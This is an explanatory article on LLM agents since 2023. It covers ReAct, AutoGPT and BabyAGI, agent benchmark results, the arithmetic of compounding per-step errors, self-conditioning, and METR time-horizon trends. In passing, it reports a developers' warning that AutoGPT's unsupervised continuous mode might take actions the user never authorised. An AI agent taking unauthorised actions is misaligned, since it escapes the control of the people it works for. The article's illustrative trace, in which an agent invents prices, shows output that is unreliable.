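# LLM agents since 2024: from open-ended loops to constrained workflows, and the reliability problems behind the change

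## What is an LLM agent, and why did the first open-ended ones fail?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling software tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it declares the task finished or something stops it. Developers use agents to fix bugs in code, answer research questions and handle customer requests. The first agents to attract wide public attention appeared in the spring of 2023. They chose their own steps from a short statement of a goal, and they failed at most of what testers asked them to do. During 2024, many developers responded by moving decisions out of the model and into ordinary code. From 2025, stronger models let developers return to freer designs, with new limits.

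An agent is built around a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, a program that has learned to continue a given text by training on an enormous amount of text. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the instructions, the goal, the record of earlier actions and any documents must all fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

An LLM can only write text, so it needs tool calls to do things like look up today's price of a kettle. The builder describes the available tools in the context window, the model writes a structured request (such as the word "search" and a phrase to search for), and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. This software, called the harness or scaffold, also runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces any limits. A step is one model call and the action it triggers, and a trajectory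 is all the steps in one attempt at a task.

### Reasoning, acting, observing

The loop predates the agents that made it famous. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between writing a thought, issuing an action and reading an observation. At step *t*, the model picks its next action from a context of all the observations *o* and actions *a* so far, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ). *ReAct* changed this setup by counting free text as a kind of action. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, so the model can read a plan or a progress note at the next step.

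ReAct tested this loop on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, with six worked examples in its prompt and three commands. One command fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the last submitted an answer. The model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with the loop and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without tools. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, the loop scored 60.9% and step-by-step reasoning 56.3%.

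The team read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand and found that the two methods failed in different ways. When the model reasoned without tools, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures. With the loop, they accounted for none, but 47% of failures were reasoning errors and another 23% began with a search that returned nothing useful. The reasoning errors included a pattern that the team saw only with the loop, in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the cycle. The team recorded this fault, which people would soon associate with AutoGPT, about half a year before AutoGPT existed.

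The loop did much better at a text-based household game called ALFWorld and a simulated shop called WebShop, where it beat systems trained specially for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. In those experiments, small changes such as swapping in synonyms hurt performance. If that is right, the gains might not carry over to an agent given an arbitrary goal, because it would have no matching example to follow.

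### Agents and workflows

Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that the word "agent" has many possible definitions and that most people who use it assume everyone else shares theirs. He praises Anthropic's guide of the same title, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for developers in December 2024, as an exception. The guide uses "agentic systems" as the umbrella term for workflows, in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

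To write a report, a workflow might call the model for an outline, check the outline, and call the model again for the text, always in that order. An agent given the same job might start by searching, drafting, or asking a question, and might change the outline halfway through.

Workflows and agents are two ends of a scale. In one design in the guide, a central model splits a job into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and combines the results. Anthropic lists this as a workflow because code fixes that pattern, but the model decides while running what the subtasks are and how many it needs. Even Anthropic's agents commonly stop after a maximum number of rounds and pause at certain points for a person. An open-ended agent is near the agent end of the scale and decides which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop.

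### One cycle of AutoGPT

AutoGPT came out on 30 March 2023. Its creator was Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the game and software company Significant Gravitas, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. According to the project's documentation, AutoGPT lets a language model repeatedly decide what to do, while the software feeds the results of its actions back into the prompt, the text sent to the model.

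Suppose a user sets the goal "find the three cheapest electric kettles that hold at least 1.5 litres, and save their names and prices in a file". The harness first assembles a prompt containing constraints, an instruction to the model to evaluate itself, the resources and commands it can use, and the format in which to reply (*technical dive into autogpt*, from the newsletter sudoapps). GPT-4's reply has labelled parts, including thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work (Yang, Yue and He, 2023, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*). The plan is in effect a task list: search for kettles, compare prices, write the file. The reply also names one command with its arguments, here a web search.

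The harness then extracts the command from the reply. By default it waits for the user to approve the command, approve a series of commands in advance, type a comment or quit. The front page of the code repository, *Auto-GPT*, listed these options that spring. Once the user approves, the harness runs the search and saves the result in a memory store, by default a file on the user's own computer. For the next prompt, it retrieves the stored entries that seem relevant and adds them to the goal and the rest of the prompt. GPT-4 then writes a new plan and command, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a command that declares the task complete.

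### One cycle of BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, who runs a venture capital firm, shared the design behind BabyAGI on Twitter two days before AutoGPT's release. He then published a pared-down version with 140 lines, 105 of them code. Its front page, *babyagi*, describes an infinite loop built around a task list.

The user supplies an objective and a first task. The program takes the task at the top of the list and sends it to the language model with the objective, a step Nakajima called the "execution agent". It stores the answer in Pinecone, a vector database, which holds each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. According to Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?*, the program uses this database to fetch earlier results as context for later tasks. A second model call reads the objective, the latest result and the open tasks, and writes new tasks. A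 third call sorts the list, and the program then takes the new top task.

With the kettle objective, the first task might be "make a task list". The model answers with five tasks, the sorting call puts "look up kettle prices" first, and the loop starts on that task. But the execution agent in this version can't look up prices, because it only writes text and has no browser or search engine. LangChain, a library for building such programs, has its own version, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". LangChain's later documentation, *BabyAGI*, has an example without tools that produces a good task list but no concrete results.

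BabyAGI also shows why the scale matters more than the labels. Code fixed the order of its three model calls, as in a workflow. But the model wrote the task list that determined what the calls were about, and the original loop had no stopping condition.

### How a loop goes wrong

The trace below is invented. It shows an AutoGPT-like agent working on the kettle goal in continuous mode, where no user approves its commands.

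| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "cheapest electric kettle 1.5 litre" | Ten links, mostly to review articles |
| 2 | Open the first link | A summary of the article: five kettles, no prices |
| 3 | Search "cheapest electric kettle 1.5 litre price" | Almost the same ten links |
| 4 | Open the first link | The same summary |
| 5 | Search "what makes a good kettle" | An article about limescale |
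| 6 | Write a file, "limescale guide" | File saved |
| 7 | Write a file with three kettles and their prices | File saved |
| 8 | Declare the task complete | The program exits |

Steps 3 and 4 repeat steps 1 and 2 with slightly different search wording, so a simple rule against identical commands would not catch the repetition. At step 5 the agent drifts because its latest result was about the merits of kettles, so its next action is too. By step 6 it is writing a document nobody wanted. At step 7 the file contains prices that were not in any earlier result. The agent then stops too early, with a file that looks finished.

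### Scores against people

Two benchmarks from 2023 show how far such systems were from ordinary human performance. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One of the easier ones asks for the actual enrolment in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, so software can mark the responses. The questions range from Level 1, which needs at most one tool and about five steps, to Level 3, which may need any number of tools and steps.

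| Correct answers on GAIA | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with tools a person picked for each question | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

AutoGPT's 0.4% at Level 2 means it answered one question out of 245 correctly, fewer than GPT-4 did with no tools. One of the benchmark's co-authors worked at AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. The team said AutoGPT's prompt and settings might have limited GPT-4's performance, and called for a new evaluation. GPT-4 did far better when a person chose its plugins, which suggests that much of AutoGPT's trouble came from letting the loop choose the tools and decide everything after that. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the plugins also gave GPT-4 different tools from AutoGPT's.

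The other benchmark, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), set agents 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages. A program checked whether the agent had achieved the intended result, for example whether the right post was in the right forum. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, averaging just under two minutes per task.

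By the spring of 2024, agents had made some progress on GAIA. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that on the benchmark's private test questions, AutoGPT scored 5%, the best system listed scored about 26%, and people scored 91%. Later agents have done much better. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent answered about 65% of GAIA's public questions, and models have improved a great deal since.

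### Why they failed

Observers at the time most readily blamed the failures on weak planning. GPT-4 could break a goal into sensible parts but had trouble carrying them out. *Agents on the Brain*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, described agents that struggled with their own subtasks, did not step back when they needed to, and got stuck repeating the same action.

The most direct test of the AutoGPT design came in June 2023, when Yang and colleagues adapted it to the shopping tasks in WebShop and the household tasks in ALFWorld and tested it with different models. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 24% of the shopping tasks and 48.5% of the household tasks, better than small models trained specifically for each (22.7% and 30.6%). With GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 12% and 7.5%. With Vicuna, an open model, it scored zero on WebShop because Vicuna could not produce replies in the required format,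 so the harness had no commands to run. All the models were also given examples of tool use. They performed poorly with tool descriptions alone and markedly better with one to three examples. The loop could complete some tasks, but it depended heavily on the strongest model then available, a narrow set of actions, and examples prepared in advance.

The loss of context made planning harder still. A trajectory soon outgrows the context window, so the harness has to shorten it, summarise it or move parts of it into the memory store, and each of these loses something. AutoGPT used GPT-3.5, the weaker model, to summarise files, and a summary can easily drop the one number the task depends on, as at step 2 of the trace. Loading documents into the store involved a similar trade-off. AutoGPT's developers explained that longer pieces each carried more information but could leave less room for everything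 else. A note that a search was useless helps only if the harness retrieves it when the model is about to repeat that search.

BabyAGI's prompt for creating tasks was a further weakness. A copy on a personal wiki page, *BabyAGI*, instructs the model to create new tasks "based on the result" of the last one, without overlapping with *incomplete* tasks. The prompt doesn't list finished tasks, so the model could propose work it had already done. Each new batch of tasks was also based on the last result as well as the objective, which made the agent likely to drift from that objective.

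Language models also write plausible text when they lack facts, and this does more harm in a loop than in a chat. If a model invents a price at step 7, the price goes into the record, and the model treats it as an observation in later steps. Tools reduce the problem, as the ReAct failures showed, but don't remove it. In WebArena, GPT-3.5 made up answers, repeated invalid actions or exceeded the step limit.

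Even when each step is fairly dependable, small chances of error add up over a long task. These errors would have mattered less if something had caught them, but the early agents mostly lacked a checker, meaning a test, a rule, a second model or a person that accepts or rejects the result of a step. AutoGPT's prompt did ask for self-criticism, but the same model wrote the criticism from the same context. The WebShop results suggest that this offered little protection. With GPT-4, the agent bought something in 34 of the 50 shopping tasks, and only 12 of those purchases matched the request on product, options and price. With GPT-3.5, it made 43 purchases and got 6 right. Anthropic later wrote that an agent needs "ground truth" at each step, meaning evidence from outside itself, such as the output of a program it has just run.

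Agents had the same problem deciding when to stop. If an agent stops when the model declares the task finished or impossible, it depends on that judgement being right. In the WebArena test, GPT-4 judged this unreliably under both versions of the instructions. The first version told the agent to stop if it believed a task could not be done, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed that sentence, its success on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

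The first agents could also be expensive to run, because every step was another paid call to a model and the programs had no spending limits of their own. Nakajima warned that running BabyAGI continuously could lead to high usage of OpenAI's service. AutoGPT's developers called their program "quite expensive to run" and told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. They also advised against its continuous mode, in which no person approves the commands, because the program might "run forever" or take actions the user would never have authorised. Requiring approval let users stop the program, but they had to watch it run. AutoGPT also took slightly longer than people did on the GAIA test. It averaged 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question and 11.7 on a Level 2 question, while people averaged 6.8 and 10.5 and got nearly all of them right.

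### Where things stood at the start of 2024

Public interest had run far ahead of all this. On 21 April 2023, less than a month after its release, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and use stars to bookmark projects they like. Sequoia Capital noted that this was more than the programming language Go had. A year later AutoGPT had 161,310, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

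Stars are little evidence of use, and the developers claimed less for their programs than their admirers did. AutoGPT's front page described the program as "just an experiment" that might not do well in complex business settings. The project's documentation promised an agent that can do any task, but a footnote added that "it isn't quite there yet". Nakajima wrote that the name BabyAGI, which came out of the reaction to his original post, was not meant to imply artificial general intelligence. *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023), an overview of the field published in June 2023, set out planning, memory and tool use as the parts of an agent. In it, Lilian Weng counted both programs among several "proof-of-concepts demos", though she thought the general idea was powerful.

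Indirect evidence suggests that few people relied on such agents for real work. Developers published disclaimers, the agents scored poorly on benchmarks, and the AutoGPT team later rebuilt its product along different lines. At the end of 2024, after a year of work with dozens of teams, Anthropic still described agents as "emerging in production" and reported that the most successful systems it had seen used simple, composable patterns.

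## Why does a small error rate per step ruin a long task?

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a task takes 20 steps that all have to be right, the agent completes the task only about 36% of the time. This calculation depends on assumptions that real agents only partly meet.

### The basic model

Suppose each step has the same chance *p* of succeeding, regardless of how earlier steps went, and nothing repairs an error. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for all *n* steps it is *p*ⁿ.

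| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Solving *p*ⁿ = 0.5 for *n* gives the last column, *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). When *p* is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. A rise from 99% to 99.9%, which looks negligible on a test of single steps, moves the point where success falls to 50% from 69 steps to 693. A user who wants 80% success instead of 50% can allow only 22 steps at 99% accuracy per step.

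Step reliabilities still multiply when code sets the order of the steps. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) calculate the reliability of a sequential workflow as the product of the reliabilities of its parts, again assuming independent failures. One weak part can cause most of the failures. For example, a workflow with nineteen steps at 99.9% reliability and one at 80% is 78% reliable overall.

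### One check and one retry

If a checker spots every error in the 20-step task and lets the agent retry that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time. Apart from the checking itself, this adds only one extra attempt per task on average.

An imperfect checker helps less. Suppose it misses a fifth of errors but never rejects a correct result, and the agent keeps whatever the second attempt produces. The first attempt is right 95% of the time. The checker catches an error in another 4% of cases, and retrying fixes 95% of those, adding 3.8 percentage points. The success rate is then 98.8% per step and about 79% over 20 steps. If the checker also rejects a tenth of correct results, the agent sometimes replaces a good answer with a bad one, and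 the 20-step success rate falls to about 71%.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge agents' individual steps, reports that models acting as checkers overlook factual mistakes and broken rules, especially small ones in long texts.

### Errors that repeat

A retry helps only if the second attempt can come out differently. Suppose half the errors occur on steps the model gets wrong every time, perhaps because it always misreads a certain kind of price table. Even with the perfect checker, the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly is about 59%, not 95%.

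Voting has the same weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each move was handled by a fresh model call that saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer, requiring a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With *p* at 95% and *k* at 3, that is 99.985%.

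The formula assumes independent votes. To make the votes more independent, the team discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in those cases. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

If *p* is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. At 40%, a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. When o4-mini also looked eight moves ahead on disputed steps, it could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side, while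 calls that considered only one move at a time failed beyond 11. Different models mostly had trouble with different moves, so a second model might be more useful than a second attempt by the same one.

Correlated errors can also make *p*ⁿ too pessimistic. If every step succeeds in half of all tasks, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in the other half, the average per step is still 95%. But average success over 20 steps is 56%, not the 36% that *p*ⁿ gives, because the errors all fall in the harder half. Raising a benchmark's average step accuracy to a power is therefore risky.

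### Errors that do no harm, and errors that nobody can undo

In the basic model, every error is fatal, but many real errors aren't. A useless search, for example, wastes little more than a step. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose separate error rates for the few decisive points in a text and for the rest. If only 4 of the 20 steps are decisive, each of those succeeds 95% of the time, and mistakes on the other 16 are harmless, the task succeeds 81% of the time. However, their model covers words rather than agent steps, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

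Other errors do harm only until something repairs them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose that at each step an agent on track has a 5% chance of going off track, and an agent off track has a 50% chance of returning. The share of agents on track settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, and is the same after 200 steps as after 20. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test against real systems, and it applies only to tasks in which only the final state counts.

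Irreversible actions matter most because later steps can't correct a mistake in them. If the kettle-buying agent of the previous section writes a wrong price in its file, it can correct the price ten steps later. If it orders the wrong kettle, emails a customer or deletes a database, a later step may limit the damage but often can't undo it, so the check has to come before the action. A careless retry can also do harm, as when an agent gets no confirmation of a payment and pays again. If 19 steps are fully repairable and one irreversible step succeeds 95% of the time, the task can't succeed more than 95% of the time, however often the agent retries the other 19.

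### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns text rather than actions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In a debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, argued that such models are "doomed". In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture a year later, LeCun (2024) argues that if each token has a chance *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. He calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

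With a 1% chance of error per token, half of all answers would be wrong after 69 tokens, or roughly fifty words. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). It depends just as heavily on errors never being corrected.

Critics disputed the assumption that errors are permanent. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant (the writer Gwern, according to Arbuzov and colleagues) replied that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a wrapper around the model could detect an error, back up and try something else. The analysis in *Limits of Reliability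 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

A weaker form of LeCun's argument survives this reply. Another participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that a mistake can take a model into situations unlike its training text, where it has seen few examples of how to recover. The participant cited a chess game in which GPT-4 played legal moves for a long time, then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal. This version assumes only that a model gets worse after a mistake, not that errors are independent or permanent.

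Models can recover from errors, but not reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including those without special training in reasoning, showed some ability to correct errors planted in their reasoning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that models often can correct their own errors but need a prompt to do so.

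### Does accuracy per step hold up?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure of execution. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

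All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when they did either task alone, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

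Accuracy per turn also fell as the turns went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total could not by itself explain the fall. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, probably because the context was longer. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call **self-conditioning**. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

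Larger models lasted for more turns, and models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But even these models showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the team added errors to their history.

Reasoning did fix this problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which have learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not fix it. The team suggests that the Qwen3 models may have stayed accurate because their training rewards right answers over likely continuations, or because the harness removes their earlier reasoning, so they start afresh each turn.

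Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Using reasoning, GPT-5, released in August 2025, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

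Keeping a running total is very different from a task like booking a flight, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from more realistic agent tests. They estimated that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

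### Later tests

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process 400 records one by one while keeping count of them. The model never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps in all. When Serval raised one count by ten, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. An exact reminder of the true count before each later message corrected the model within two steps in every run. This fault differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly each time. But the final count is still wrong without the reminders, and a checker that looks only at single steps would miss the error.

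One way to try to limit the effect of past errors is to hide them from the model. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but the model needed only the last total for their task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite for agents on decision-making tasks. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full context and by about 50% with a shortened one. Padding the context with extra text didn't significantly change the rate of decline, so the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text.

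Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, compute a cryptographic checksum through a much longer chain of 196 tool calls, copying exact numbers from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per step, the basic model predicts 14% success. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were right. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some of those were development runs that the team had stopped. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate was 20%.

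The runs succeeded far less often when the harness did not return the model's own earlier reasoning to it at each turn. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do better when they start afresh. The best way to handle old reasoning probably depends on the model and on what it must remember for the task.

Agents can finish longer tasks than before mainly because they have become more reliable and better at recovering from errors, according to METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks agents can complete. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports METR's explanation but warns that most agents still have limited ability to detect and reverse a mistake made deep into a task.

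## How long a task can agents finish?

METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, succeeded about half the time on tasks of about five minutes. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about 16 hours. For an 80% success rate, the Mythos figure falls to about four hours. Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter times on ordinary work.

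### Timing people, then agents

For most of 2026, METR's test had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigned each task a length. METR timed software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid times, so it used an expert's estimate.

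Agents then got the same instructions and worked alone, usually making several attempts at each task, and a program marked the results. How long the agent itself took doesn't count. For each agent, METR fits the curve

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* is higher for abler agents, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.8.

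A horizon is not a limit. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails some one-hour tasks and completes some 40-hour ones.

### The trend since 2024

The table gives estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised test that METR introduced early in 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
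|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The revised test gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks, because the old test gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The revision lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

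The longest estimates are the least reliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. To place an agent on the curve, METR also needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the 16-hour estimate for Mythos Preview came with the same warning in May 2026. It was the last point METR added to that version of the plot.

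METR published a successor test on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress is still exponential on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which fits METR's own figure for models since 2023.

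Models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

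### The gap between 50% and 80%

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates of the task length that model can handle, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

On METR's curve, the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A 50% chance of success is even odds, and an 80% chance is odds of four to one. If doubling a task's length halves the agent's odds, the length has to be halved twice to raise the chance from 50% to 80%, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this in March 2025, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's success rate fell more gradually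 with length, so tasks had to be shortened more to reach 80%, and its 80% horizon was about one-eleventh of its 50% horizon.

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that agents have a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that each further minute of human working time brings the same chance of failure, given no failure so far. This is the previous section's *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. Success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *T* is the half-life:

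*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, close to the quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents will be able to do a job 99% of the time about four years after they can do it half the time.

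People didn't fit this curve. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours would leave only 0.4% by then. (Ord's essay says 6.25%, which allows one halving for each doubling of the time, but the gap is large either way.)

### Ord's correction

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to Ord's:

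*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

At *k* = 1, this is the constant hazard rate. Below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Each doubling of the time since the start multiplies it by 2^(*k* − 1), which is 0.76 at *k* = 0.6. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model, and in February 2026 Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the original hypothesis was probably wrong. Ord puts *k* at around 0.6 for agents, with little change over the years, and at about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.37 and a half-life of 1.5 hours, the formula gives people a 22% chance of success at 12 hours, in line with what METR saw.

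For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the correction makes a large difference.

| With *T* = 16 hours | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

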